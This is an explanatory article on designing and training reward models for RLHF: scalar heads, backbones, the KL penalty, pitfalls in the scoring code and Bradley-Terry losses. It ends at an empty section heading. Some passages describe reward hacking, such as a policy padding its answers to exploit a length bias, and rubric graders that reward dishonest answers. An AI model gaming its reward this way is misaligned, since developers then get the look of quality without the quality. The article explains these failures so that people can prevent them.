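# Training a reward model for a language model: design, data, and shortcuts such as preferring long answers

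## What a reward model is and how it is used in training

A reward model is a language model that developers have adapted to score responses. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, which should be higher for responses that people prefer. Developers use these scores to train a second language model, whose responses shift toward whatever scores well. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, the output receives a reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely.

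Developers need a scorer because the first phase of training, pretraining, teaches a language model to continue text, which differs from answering questions. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and it produces text by repeatedly sampling one. In pretraining, developers fit the model to an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, by raising the probability of the token that really came next. The resulting model can continue almost any text, but it may continue a question with more questions, since many web pages contain lists of them. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, called the pretraining objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token on a web page is a different goal from following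 a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

Supervised fine-tuning continues next-token training on a much smaller set of examples in which somebody has written a good answer to a prompt. This teaches the model to respond like an assistant. However, it scores the model's predictions token by token against one particular text, so it can penalize a harmless change of wording as much as a wrong date. It also gives the model no information about which of its own answers are poor.

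For some tasks, a simple rule can score a whole answer. A program, for example, passes its tests or fails them. For a request such as "explain this contract to my father", possible measures include overlap with a reference answer, sentence length and the number of spelling mistakes, but a useless answer can do well on all of them. In *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), OpenAI gave this as its reason for using human preferences: the problems it wanted to solve were "complex and subjective", and simple automatic metrics did not fully capture them. People can often tell which of two explanations is better without being able to state a rule. A reward model is an attempt to learn the rule from many such judgments.

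### The three steps of InstructGPT

In 2020, OpenAI used human feedback to train models to write better summaries, in *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. In 2022, it extended the method to general instructions with the InstructGPT models, whose training method is still the standard introduction to the subject. Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3, OpenAI's pretrained language model of the time, and hired about 40 contractors as annotators to judge which responses were better.

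1. **Demonstrations.** Annotators wrote good answers to prompts. Some prompts came from OpenAI's customers and some from the annotators themselves, about 13,000 in all. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers.
2. **A reward model.** For each of about 33,000 prompts, annotators ranked between four and nine model responses from best to worst. The researchers split every ranking into preference pairs, each with one chosen and one rejected response. They then took a fine-tuned model, replaced its output layer with a small layer that returns a single number, and trained it to score the chosen response above the rejected one.
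3. **Reinforcement learning.** The fine-tuned model from the first step now became the policy, the usual name for the model in training. It generated a response to a prompt, the reward model scored the response, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the policy to make responses with better-than-expected scores more probable. This step used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels.

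A reward model is appealing mostly because it can score every new answer the policy generates throughout training, far more than 40 people could read. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert compares the reward model to the environment in ordinary reinforcement learning. In a video game, the rules of the game determine the reward, but here developers have to build a learned model to provide it.

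The second and third steps can alternate. Annotators compare answers from the newest policy, and the researchers retrain the reward model on the larger set of comparisons. But most of the InstructGPT comparisons came from the supervised models, and only some from policies that had been through PPO. Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to score policies with up to 175 billion, partly to save computation and partly because training a reward model at the larger size could be unstable.

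Annotators preferred the answers of the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3 about 85% of the time, and they preferred even a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full-size GPT-3. OpenAI estimated that this improvement took under 2% of the computation and data used in pretraining, and it described the training as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had.

Annotators rank answers rather than grade each one out of seven mainly because grades need a shared scale. One annotator's six is another's four, and the same person may grade more harshly at some times than at others. A strict annotator and a lenient one can still agree on which of two answers is better, so a comparison removes much of this noise. Ranking several responses together also produces many preference pairs, with six from four responses and 36 from nine.

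A drawback of comparisons is that they don't measure absolute quality, since one answer wins even when both are bad. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to all of them leaves every predicted preference unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero by shifting the scores so that the annotators' own demonstrations averaged 0. They also collected grades from one to seven, but for evaluating finished models.

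### The objective and the KL penalty

In the third step the policy does not simply chase the highest score. The quantity that training maximizes is the expected score minus a charge for moving away from the model that the policy started from:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \,\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)} \,\right]$$

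Here $x$ is a prompt from the training set $D$, $y$ is a response from the policy $\pi$, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score. $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to that response, and $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability under a frozen copy of the supervised model. When the two probabilities are equal, the logarithm of their ratio is zero, so there is no penalty. When training has made a response ten times as likely, the penalty is $\beta \log 10$, or about $2.3\beta$. The average of this log-ratio over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, which is why the penalty is called the KL penalty.

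Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to reduce overoptimization, which is training against a reward model past the point where real quality begins to fall. The reward model learned from responses fairly close to those of the starting model. Its scores for very different responses are extrapolations, and the penalty lowers the policy's reward for producing them.

Their preferred version added another term to keep the policy good at predicting ordinary pretraining text, because the plain objective had lowered results on several public language benchmarks. OpenAI found this more effective than raising $\beta$. Not all recent training uses the KL penalty. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) describes runs on an open NVIDIA model that omit it, with rewards from automatic checks or written grading criteria.

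Direct preference optimization (DPO) serves the same purpose without training a separate reward model. It trains the policy directly on the preference pairs, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, with the starting model as reference. DPO is simpler to run, but it does not produce a stand-alone model for scoring new answers.

### Other uses of the score

A reward model can improve answers without further training. In best-of-n selection, a developer samples n responses to one prompt, scores them all with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. Because this changes no parameters, it is a convenient way to try out a reward model, but each answer takes n times as much computation to generate.

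Developers can also discard the low-scoring responses and fine-tune a model on the rest, which is called rejection sampling. In a December lecture, *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, Lambert (2026) describes current practice as many rounds of generating, scoring and updating. In each round, a model generates new responses, a reward model or a language-model judge scores them, and developers use the scores to update the model through DPO, PPO or rejection sampling.

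Finally, a reward model's average score over a fixed set of prompts can rank whole models. Ouyang and colleagues used this score to choose among versions of their supervised model. After the first pass through the demonstrations, further passes worsened the model's fit to held-out demonstrations but raised both the reward-model score and the human ratings, so here the score was the better guide. They also used it to choose the introductory text placed before GPT-3's prompts, after two of them had each spent an hour looking for the best one. If the same reward model both trains a policy and ranks it against others, any error in the scores counts twice in that policy's favor.

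### Shortcuts and reward hacking

A preference pair contains two texts and a record of which one an annotator chose, but no direct label of quality. Any feature that correlates with being chosen can therefore raise the reward model's score. A shortcut is a surface feature, such as length, that the reward model scores in place of quality.

Suppose that annotators compare answers to thousands of questions, and that the longer answer wins 65% of the pairs because it usually contains more information. A reward model can then fit the data better by adding to an answer's score for length, whatever the extra words are. Suppose it then scores two answers to the question "At what temperature does water boil at sea level?" Both give 100 °C, but one stops there, while the other also restates the question, adds a paragraph on the history of the thermometer and ends with a summary. Annotators would choose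 the shorter answer, but the reward model scores it 2.0 and the longer one 2.6.

Suppose also that the starting model pads its answer one time in a hundred. If these are the only two possible answers, the policy that maximizes the objective above multiplies the odds of the padded answer by $e^{0.6/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$, this factor is about 400, and padding rises from 1% of answers to about 80%. With $\beta = 0.3$, the factor is about 7, and padding rises only to 7%. A stronger KL penalty therefore limits the damage, but it would hold back a real improvement worth 0.6 points just as much.

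This outcome is an example of reward hacking, in which a model gets a higher score through flaws in the reward without doing what was wanted. Despite the name, the model doesn't need to plan it, because training raises the probability of whatever scored well, which in this case was padding. Best-of-n selection has the same weakness, since it would pick the padded answer whenever one turned up in the sample.

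### Reward models at the end of 2026

In the InstructGPT recipe, a learned reward model supplied all the scores for the reinforcement learning step. Reward models are now used alongside verifiable rewards, which come from checking the answer, for example by running tests on a program or comparing a number with the known solution, rather than from a learned model. Lambert lists reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF as the main methods for training a model after pretraining. Reinforcement learning of all kinds has also grown greatly. The lecture cites an estimate by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that all training after pretraining took 5% of the combined computation of Anthropic and OpenAI at the start of 2024 and 55% by the end of 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%.

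Much of what people ask of an assistant still has no checkable answer. Lambert (2026) noted in the talk *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that developers rely heavily on language models as graders in such domains. The grader often works from a rubric, a list of explicit criteria. As *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) explains, a judge model assesses each criterion and the results are combined into one reward, which extends reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks but makes it depend strongly on the quality of the judge. Rubrics do not eliminate reward hacking, because a rubric is still a stand-in for what developers want. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) treats the exploitability of rubrics as a safety property and tests whether machine-written rubrics reward a dishonest answer over an honest admission that a question has no answer.

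For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a large Chinese open model, replaces the learned reward model that outputs only a number with a generative one. A generative reward model is a language model that writes out its verdict, often after reasoning. Here the policy itself is the reward model, guided by rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answering. The report says that a minimal set of human annotations is enough.

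NVIDIA has also moved to generative reward models but relies more on human comparisons. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes training one on human preference data, and cites earlier work in which such models generalized better than standard ones and so reduced the risk of reward hacking. With *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the company released a 550-billion-parameter generative reward model it had used for RLHF. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes training on verifiable rewards and human preferences together, with each response sent to the matching verifier or reward model. NVIDIA collected new preference data for the chat part of this training. Lambert still writes in his textbook that generative reward models tend to score lower than standard ones on reward model evaluations. These reports suggest that at least two large developers no longer see that as a reason to avoid them.

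The risk of reward hacking now also affects the order of training. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open recipe from Amazon, arranges its eight stages largely by how easily a policy could game the reward. Mathematics and code, which have strict checks, come early in the reinforcement learning. RLHF comes last to minimize the time the policy spends training on the reward that is easiest to exploit. That final stage raised the model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of open-ended requests, from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Arena-Hard's judge is itself a language model, so these gains are weaker evidence of what people prefer than the human ratings behind InstructGPT.

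## Turning a language model into a scorer

An ordinary reward model is a chat model with a different output layer. A transformer, the usual design for a language model, passes its tokens through a stack of layers that produces a list of a few thousand numbers for each token, called its final hidden state. In a model that writes text, the output layer turns this list into next-token probabilities. To build a scorer, a developer keeps the stack, called the backbone, and replaces the output layer with a scalar head, a small linear layer that turns one hidden state into one number. Lambert describes this as the most common way to implement a reward model.

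### From hidden state to score

Scoring a response takes four steps:

1. Join the prompt and the response into one text and close it with the end-of-sequence token, a marker that the text is finished.
2. Run the backbone over the whole text once, without generating anything.
3. Take the final hidden state at the last real token and ignore the hidden states at all other positions.
4. Multiply each number in that hidden state by the matching weight in the head, and add up the products.

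In symbols, the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$r(x,y) = w^{\top} h_{\text{last}} + b$$

where $h_{\text{last}}$ is the hidden state, $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant that sets the zero point of the scores.

Suppose a tiny backbone has hidden states of only three numbers, and the head has weights (0.4, 0.2, 0.5) and $b = 0$. A response whose final hidden state is (0.5, −1.0, 2.0) scores 0.2 − 0.2 + 1.0 = 1.0. Another response, whose final hidden state is (0.5, −1.0, 0.4), scores 0.2 − 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.2. The two hidden states differ only in the third number, by 1.6, and the head multiplies that number by 0.5, so the scores differ by 0.8.

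The head is tiny compared with the backbone and can only weigh what the backbone has already computed. In *You Only Judge Once*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) built a scorer for text, images and video on a backbone with 4 billion parameters and hidden states of 2,560 numbers. A linear head would need 2,560 weights, fewer than one for every million in the backbone. They chose a larger, two-layer head with about 2.6 million weights, still less than 0.1% of the total.

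### Why the score comes from the last token

Language models of this kind process text from left to right, so the hidden state at a token can depend only on that token and the ones before it. Only the state at the last token can therefore reflect the whole response. The state halfway through, for example, contains no information about a mistake in the final sentence.

The head produces a number at every token. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), which reproduced OpenAI's early summarization work with open models, shows the head's output along one summary that ended "leave me alone?". The output was −4.63 at "leave", −3.93 at "me", −1.83 at "alone", 0.24 at the question mark and 0.65 at the end token. Only the 0.65 is a score, because training had adjusted the output only at the end token. The outputs at other tokens were almost always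 negative, whatever the quality of the text.

A developer could instead use pooling, which combines the hidden states of all tokens. *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023) compared four options for a reward model built on Meta's LLaMA. The last token of the text worked best, and taking the maximum of each hidden-state dimension across all tokens worked worst. The end-of-sequence token, which comes right after the last text token, did clearly worse than that token. The paper's explanation is that LLaMA had not seen an end-of-sequence token in pretraining, and fewer than 200,000 preference pairs were too few to teach the model to use one. The end-of-sequence token is therefore a good place to take the score only if the backbone has learned what it means.

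*Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Preference Re-ranking* (2025) tested averaging in best-of-n selection, using four sets of prompts and two automatic safety measures on which lower is better. Averaging did worse than the last token in seven of the eight comparisons. On the Salad-Bench benchmark, the two measures were 35.2% and 68.3% without selection. Selecting by the last token cut them to 17.7% and 43.4%, while selecting by the average raised them to 43.4% and 77.3%. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) found that the choice mattered much less in classification, with averaging about 0.01 better on one dataset and about 0.01 worse on another, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last token is a sensible default for reward models, but the evidence comes from a few small comparisons.

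The left-to-right rule also lets a model score several responses in one pass. Yang and colleagues put all the candidates for a prompt into one long text and took the hidden state at the last token of each. With four candidates, this was up to 3.9 times as fast as scoring them separately. It also raised average accuracy on six benchmarks from 54.0% to 64.8% with one backbone and from 63.0% to 65.1% with another. But a later response's score depends on the responses before it, so the team shuffled the order of the responses during training.

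### Choosing the backbone

A developer can start from a base model, which has had only pretraining, from a supervised model, or from a finished instruction-tuned model.

- **Base model.** It carries no habits from another developer's chat training, but it may not know the chat format or the end token, as with LLaMA above.
- **Supervised model.** Ouyang and colleagues started from a supervised model, and so did Huang and colleagues, who used the same model to start the policy. Such a model has already learned from prompts and answers like the ones it will score.
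- **Instruction-tuned model.** It comes ready-made with broad practice at following requests, though it may bring style preferences of its own.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), NVIDIA's report on a family of open reasoning models, compares scorers built on seven different backbones. Each was tested on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score.

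| Backbone | RewardBench, overall (%) | Difficult chat pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 7B | 91.98 | 85.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 14B | 93.22 | 87.72 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 32B | 93.56 | 89.04 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 72B | 95.15 | 89.69 |
| WorldPM, 72B | 94.08 | 86.40 |
| Qwen3, 14B, thinking mode | 46.38 | 46.27 |
| Qwen3, 14B, non-thinking mode | 91.72 | 87.94 |

WorldPM is a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with extra training on about 15 million preference examples. Scorers built on it led early in training, but those built on the plain instruction-tuned model caught up and finished slightly higher. Qwen3 can reason at length before it answers (thinking mode) or answer directly. The 14B scorer did worse than guessing in thinking mode and gained 45 points when the mode was switched off. A gap that large looks more like a format mismatch than a lack of knowledge, and Wang and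 colleagues suspected that their preference data did not suit thinking mode. Even with the mode off, Qwen3 scored 1.5 points below Qwen2.5 of the same size. The team hypothesizes that this is because Qwen3's training concentrated on mathematics and code.

Accuracy rises with model size in this table, as it did in the summarization work. Huang and colleagues measured 62.8% there with 1 billion parameters, 66.9% with 2.8 billion and 68.9% with 6.9 billion, averaged over four training runs at each size.

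There is less agreement on how large the scorer should be relative to the policy. InstructGPT's scorer was much smaller than its largest policy. Wang and colleagues instead used the 72B scorer to train policies of 8 and 14 billion parameters. They found that large scorers performed better on responses unlike those in the preference data. When they trained one 7B policy with scorers of different sizes, the 72B scorer produced the best results on Arena-Hard with style taken into account. It also led to about 3% higher accuracy on a mathematics competition than the 7B scorer did. With the 7B scorer, the policy gained reward largely by writing longer responses, and training collapsed early. A KL penalty and two other stabilizing techniques extended stable training from 350 steps to 950. Training with the 72B scorer was stable without these techniques.

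A large scorer runs faster than its size suggests, because it processes a finished response in one pass, while the policy generates the response token by token. But the scorer still takes up memory, and Huang and colleagues had to move the reward model from the GPUs to main memory in their 6.9B runs.

Well-matched training data can matter more than model size. In *CRISP*, Yuan, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained scorers on Qwen3 backbones of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters to judge whether advice suits a particular culture. Each scorer picked the best of eight responses, and an automatic grader rated the chosen responses from 1 to 5. Random picks averaged 3.60. Picks by the best general-purpose scorer, which has 70 billion parameters, averaged 3.82, compared with 3.84 for the 0.6B culture scorer and 3.89 for the 4B one. Picks by a general-purpose scorer on a 0.6B Qwen3 backbone averaged 3.61,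 so the specialized training accounts for most of the gain.

The comparison is somewhat biased toward the new scorers, because the automatic grader it used had also labeled their training data. But they also led on CultureForest, a benchmark that uses a different grader. The 4B scorer reached 59.54 there, while the 70B scorer reached 55.95, slightly below the 56.93 for random choices. A small scorer can be the better choice for a narrow domain with its own preference data, but the NVIDIA results support using a large one to train a general assistant.

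### What to train, and where the head starts

Yuan and colleagues used full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter of the backbone along with the head. The main alternative is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each large weight matrix $W$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, so that the model uses $W + BA$. For a square matrix with 2,560 rows, $W$ has about 6.6 million weights. At rank 64, the setting Yang and colleagues used, $B$ has 64 columns and $A$ has 64 rows, so together they have about 330,000 weights, or 5% as many. LoRA saves a great deal of memory, but it limits how the backbone can change during training.

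The scoring head is new and needs full training in either case. In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) trained the head fully and used LoRA on the backbone, for models of 70 to 410 million parameters. When they loaded adapters into the later PPO stage, some versions of a standard software library marked them as not trainable. The policy kept generating responses and the program kept computing a loss with no error message, but the weights never changed. They fixed this by merging the trained adapter into the backbone and attaching a fresh one. Comparing the weights before and after a single update would catch the same fault in a scorer.

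Developers usually give the head small random initial weights. Huang and colleagues, following OpenAI, drew them from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d+1}$, where $d$ is the length of the hidden state. If the numbers in the hidden state are around 1 in size, the first scores will be too, however large the backbone is. With a fixed standard deviation, a longer hidden state would produce larger initial scores. After training, they adjusted the constant $b$ to set the zero point, as in InstructGPT.

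### What the final hidden state encodes

A linear head works only if a weighted sum of the hidden state's values can pick out quality or something correlated with it. Researchers test for this with a probe, a small classifier they train on the hidden states while keeping the model frozen.

A language model's hidden states contain some information about human preference before any reward training. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, probed a 2.6-billion-parameter reasoning model on a public dataset of human comparisons from Anthropic. After training on 32,000 pairs, the probe picked the preferred reply in 61.5% of 8,000 other pairs. Always choosing the longer reply was right 51.8% of the time, so the probe was using more than length. A small nonlinear network on the same hidden states reached 64.9%. These accuracies are modest and come from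 one family of models, with hidden states averaged over many tokens, but they suggest why developers train the backbone as well as the head.

Such results are also easy to inflate. The first version of the same paper reported 95.2% for a more elaborate network, but the test always put the preferred reply first. In about three quarters of the pairs, the network favored whichever reply came first. When it was tested on both orders, it scored 64.7%.

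*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) compared a policy's hidden states layer by layer. Hidden states were less similar between responses with different preference labels than between responses with the same label, and this gap widened toward the last layers. This supports computing the score from the last layers.

In *Probing Preference Representations*, Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the final hidden state of finished reward models, taken at the end token. The probes classified responses by harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, with roughly 10,000 to 15,000 training examples for each property. The clearest gain over the baseline, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, was in harmlessness. A probe on one reward model distinguished harmful from harmless responses with 90.9% accuracy, compared with 80.4% for the baseline. When a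 third label for minor harm was added, the figures were 87.3% and 75.6%. No reward model ranked high on all six properties.

The results for verbosity and complexity are harder to trust. Five reward models on different backbones have the same figure for complexity, exactly 90.9%, and three have the same figure for verbosity, exactly 82.2%. A probe that always gave the most common label would produce ties like these, so the high numbers are weak evidence that the hidden states encode either property.

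Huo and colleagues then trained ten reward models with different amounts of data and used each to train the same policy. Probe accuracy and the policy's win rate rose together, with a correlation above 0.8 for every property. More preference data could improve both, so the correlation doesn't show that better encoding caused the better policies.

They also used the hidden state to measure something the score doesn't show, which is how closely a response resembles the labeled examples. They grouped those examples by their hidden states and measured how far each new response lay from the nearest group. Leaving distant responses out of PPO training raised the policy's win rate from 57.3% to 62.5%, while leaving out the same number at random lowered it to 54.3%. The win rates come from a single training run per method, but they fit an argument in *Representation-Aware Advantage Estimation* (2026)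 that reducing a hidden state to one number throws away useful information.

### Errors that spoil the scores

A scorer returns a plausible number for almost any input, so mistakes in the surrounding code rarely cause a crash. Four of these mistakes are common enough to check for.

A scorer can give wrong scores because it reads the hidden state at the wrong position. Software processes texts in batches of equal length and fills the shorter ones with padding tokens. Lambert's example code finds the last real token by counting the real tokens and going to that position, which works when the padding comes after the text. But policies need padding before the prompt when they generate. If a ten-token text has five padding tokens in front, the same code takes the hidden state at the fifth real token. The score then changes with the length of the other texts in the batch, so scoring a response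 alone and then beside a much longer one exposes the error. When Huang and colleagues handled the positions correctly, moving the padding changed the 6.9B model's average score by only about 0.0005.

A related mistake is to use the same token for padding and for the end of the text. Code that looks for the first padding token and steps back one place will then stop at the end token and read the score one token too early. In the "leave me alone?" example, it would return 0.24 instead of 0.65. Supervised training also skips padding, so the model never learns to stop, and its responses run on.

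**A missing end token.** Developers cap the length of responses, and a response cut off at the cap has no end token. Huang and colleagues call its score undefined, because training never covered that case. Lambert warns that frequent cut-offs make scores unpredictable, and recommends scoring only finished responses and giving the rest a fixed penalty. The penalty has to be lower than ordinary scores. Huang and colleagues used −1, following earlier work, but in one of their examples a finished summary from the supervised model scored −3.4, so a cut-off response would have received a higher reward. Wang and colleagues scored unfinished reasoning and found that it usually got a low score anyway. For a different fault, mixing languages in an answer, they set the reward 10 points below the lowest score in the batch, which works on any scale.

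A scorer can perform poorly if its input uses the wrong chat template, the set of markers that show where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Templates differ between model families, and a policy and its scorer often come from different families. Wang and colleagues therefore took only the policy's final answer, without the reasoning before it, joined it to the question and applied the scorer's own template. A mismatch causes poor accuracy on pairs of responses where the better one is known, even if training seemed to go well. Testing on such pairs reveals the problem only if they pass through the same code that will score the policy's responses.

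**Truncation.** When a text exceeds the scorer's limit, software often cuts off the end, which is where the response is. In an earlier version of Kirin's experiment, this left 8.1% of the test pairs with two identical inputs, nearly all of them because the cut had removed the only part that differed. The probe gave both replies in these pairs the same score, and the test counted each tie as a mistake. Measured accuracy was 56.5%, compared with 61.5% on the pairs that still differed. Score differences of exactly zero are a sign of this problem. Huang and colleagues avoided it by shortening the prompt. If a post was too long, they dropped its last paragraph and left the summary whole.

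## Training the scorer on comparisons

The scores from a new scalar head are meaningless until developers train it on preference pairs. The standard loss comes from a statistical model for analyzing paired comparisons of any kind, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

### From hidden strengths to a loss

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that every response has a hidden strength $p$, which is a positive number, and that people's choices reflect these strengths with some noise. The probability that an annotator prefers response 1 to response 2 is its share of the combined strength:

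$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{p_1}{p_1 + p_2}$$

A response with strength 3 therefore beats one with strength 1 in 75% of comparisons. A scalar head can output any number, including a negative one, so the strength is set to $p = e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score. Lambert, in *Reward Modeling*, the textbook's chapter on the subject, then divides the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_c}$. With $r_c$ for the score of the chosen response and $r_r$ for that of the rejected one, this gives

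$$P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}) = \frac{e^{r_c}}{e^{r_c} + e^{r_r}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_c - r_r)}} = \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Its only input here is the difference between the two scores.

Training looks for the parameters that make the annotators' recorded choices as probable as possible. The probability of a whole dataset is a product over all its pairs, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum. Reversing the sign makes lower values better, which gives the Bradley-Terry loss for one pair:

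$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

The two responses in the previous section's example scored 1.0 and 0.2. If the annotator chose the first, the difference is 0.8, the predicted probability of that choice is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the annotator chose the second, the difference is −0.8, the probability 0.31 and the loss 1.17.

The lower the probability the model gave to the actual choice, the larger the correction. The slope of the loss with respect to the score difference is $-(1 - \sigma)$, so a correctly ranked pair with $\sigma = 0.69$ has a gradient weight of 1 − 0.69 = 0.31. If the model had ranked the pair the wrong way round by the same margin, the weight would be 0.69. For a pair ranked correctly by 5 points, the weight is 0.007.

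The gradient for the head is this weight times the difference between the two hidden states. In the example, the hidden states differ only in the third number, by 1.6, so the first two head weights don't change and the gradient for the third is 0.31 × 1.6, or about 0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the third head weight rises from 0.50 to 0.55. The score difference grows from 0.80 to 0.88, and the predicted preference rises from 0.69 to 0.71. Training repeats this over thousands of pairs and also updates the backbone, which makes the hidden states easier to separate.

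### Why a score is not a grade

Adding 5 to both scores in the example gives 6.0 and 5.2. The difference is still 0.8, so the predicted preference, the loss and the gradient are unchanged. The added constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because annotators only compare answers to the same prompt. The head's constant $b$ also cancels, so its gradient from this loss is zero.

A score of 2.0 on a legal question and 1.0 on a recipe therefore doesn't show that the legal answer is better. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025), an NVIDIA study of training losses, reports that its best reward model gave the responses in RewardBench scores from −33.5 to 2.7, and that a response scoring −15 was equally likely to be the chosen or the rejected one of its pair. For two answers to the same prompt, the Bradley–Terry model interprets a one-point gap as odds of about 2.7 to 1 that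 the higher-scoring answer is preferred.

Developers can therefore safely use the scores to keep the best of ten responses to the same prompt, but not to keep every response in a dataset that scores above a fixed number, because that cutoff would be strict for some prompts and lenient for others. Some reinforcement learning methods remove this problem by design. In their *Nemotron-Cascade* training, Wang and colleagues sampled eight responses to each prompt, subtracted the group's average score from each score, and divided the result by the group's standard deviation, which removed any constant shared by the eight scores.

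### Using the strength of a preference

The basic loss treats a narrow win and a crushing one alike. Many annotation schemes record the difference, for example as 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". For Llama 2, in 2023, Meta put such a number into the loss as a margin $m$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{margin}} = -\log \sigma(r_c - r_r - m)$$

The chosen response now has to win by more than $m$ points before the loss becomes small. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues proposed moving $m$ outside the logarithm, which they call the scaled loss:

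$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{scaled}} = -m \log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

This has the same effect as showing the model a "much better" pair three times and a "slightly better" pair once. It doesn't specify how far apart the scores should be. The table gives the losses for some typical cases.

| Score difference | Annotated strength | Basic loss | Margin loss | Scaled loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
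| 3 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.31 | 2.13 | 0.94 |
| −1 | 3 | 1.31 | 4.02 | 3.94 |
| −3 | 3 | 3.05 | 6.00 | 9.15 |

The margin loss stays high for a pair that the model already ranks correctly by one point, while the scaled loss is higher for the worst mistakes. The study's explanation is that a large loss on a correct prediction could pull the model away from it. Training on that pair alone can't do this, because the margin loss still pushes the two scores further apart in the right direction. The harm is more likely to be indirect, because training uses updates to widen gaps that were already wide enough to rank the responses.

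The evidence for using preference strength is mixed. On the NVIDIA data, the basic and margin losses both reached 91.5% on RewardBench, and the scaled loss reached 92.7%. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried the same variants on a larger public mixture of preference data with two small backbones. The margin loss lowered average accuracy from 72.3% to 71.2% with one backbone and from 75.2% to 74.2% with the other. The scaled loss raised it by 0.3 points with the first and lowered it by 0.4 with the second. They suspected overfitting to noisy strength labels, which were differences between ratings. For the NVIDIA data, annotators had judged the strength of each preference directly, and the team had removed the pairs with the most disagreement.

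Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because its benefit shrank as the preference data grew. A plausible explanation is that, with enough pairs, a response that is strongly preferred in one pair will also beat many others, so the model can learn how good that response is from wins and losses alone.

### Learning from rankings of more than two

InstructGPT's rankings gave between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. Ouyang and colleagues found that when they shuffled these pairs together with those from other prompts, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data. In a ranking of nine, each response appears in eight pairs, so the model is trained on the same text eight times, at different points in training, with closely related labels.

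They instead kept all the pairs from one ranking together and averaged their losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{group}} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{\text{pairs}} \log \sigma(r_c - r_r)$$

Here $K$ is the number of responses and $\binom{K}{2}$ the number of pairs. All the pairs from a prompt now contribute to the same update, which stopped the overfitting. Averaging over the pairs also keeps a ranking of nine responses from counting six times as much as a ranking of four. Processing the pairs together saves computation because the program reuses each response's score, so nine responses need nine passes through the backbone, whereas 36 separate pairs would need 72.

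A K-wise loss models the whole ranking by extending the Bradley-Terry assumption to a series of choices. The annotator picks the best of all $K$ responses, then the best of those that remain, and so on, each time with probability proportional to $e^{r}$. If a third response with a score of −0.5 joins the example, the probability of picking the first response from the three is 0.60, and the probability of then picking the second over the third is 0.67. The full ranking has probability 0.60 × 0.67 = 0.40, and the loss is −log 0.40, or about 0.92. With only two responses, the K-wise loss is identical to the Bradley-Terry loss.

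If people rank by choosing from the top down, the K-wise loss uses the data more efficiently, since the pairs from one ranking are not independent. But an annotator who ranks nine answers may well identify the best and the worst first and order the middle carelessly. The choice of loss makes no difference for datasets with only two responses per prompt, such as HelpSteer2.

### Regression on ratings

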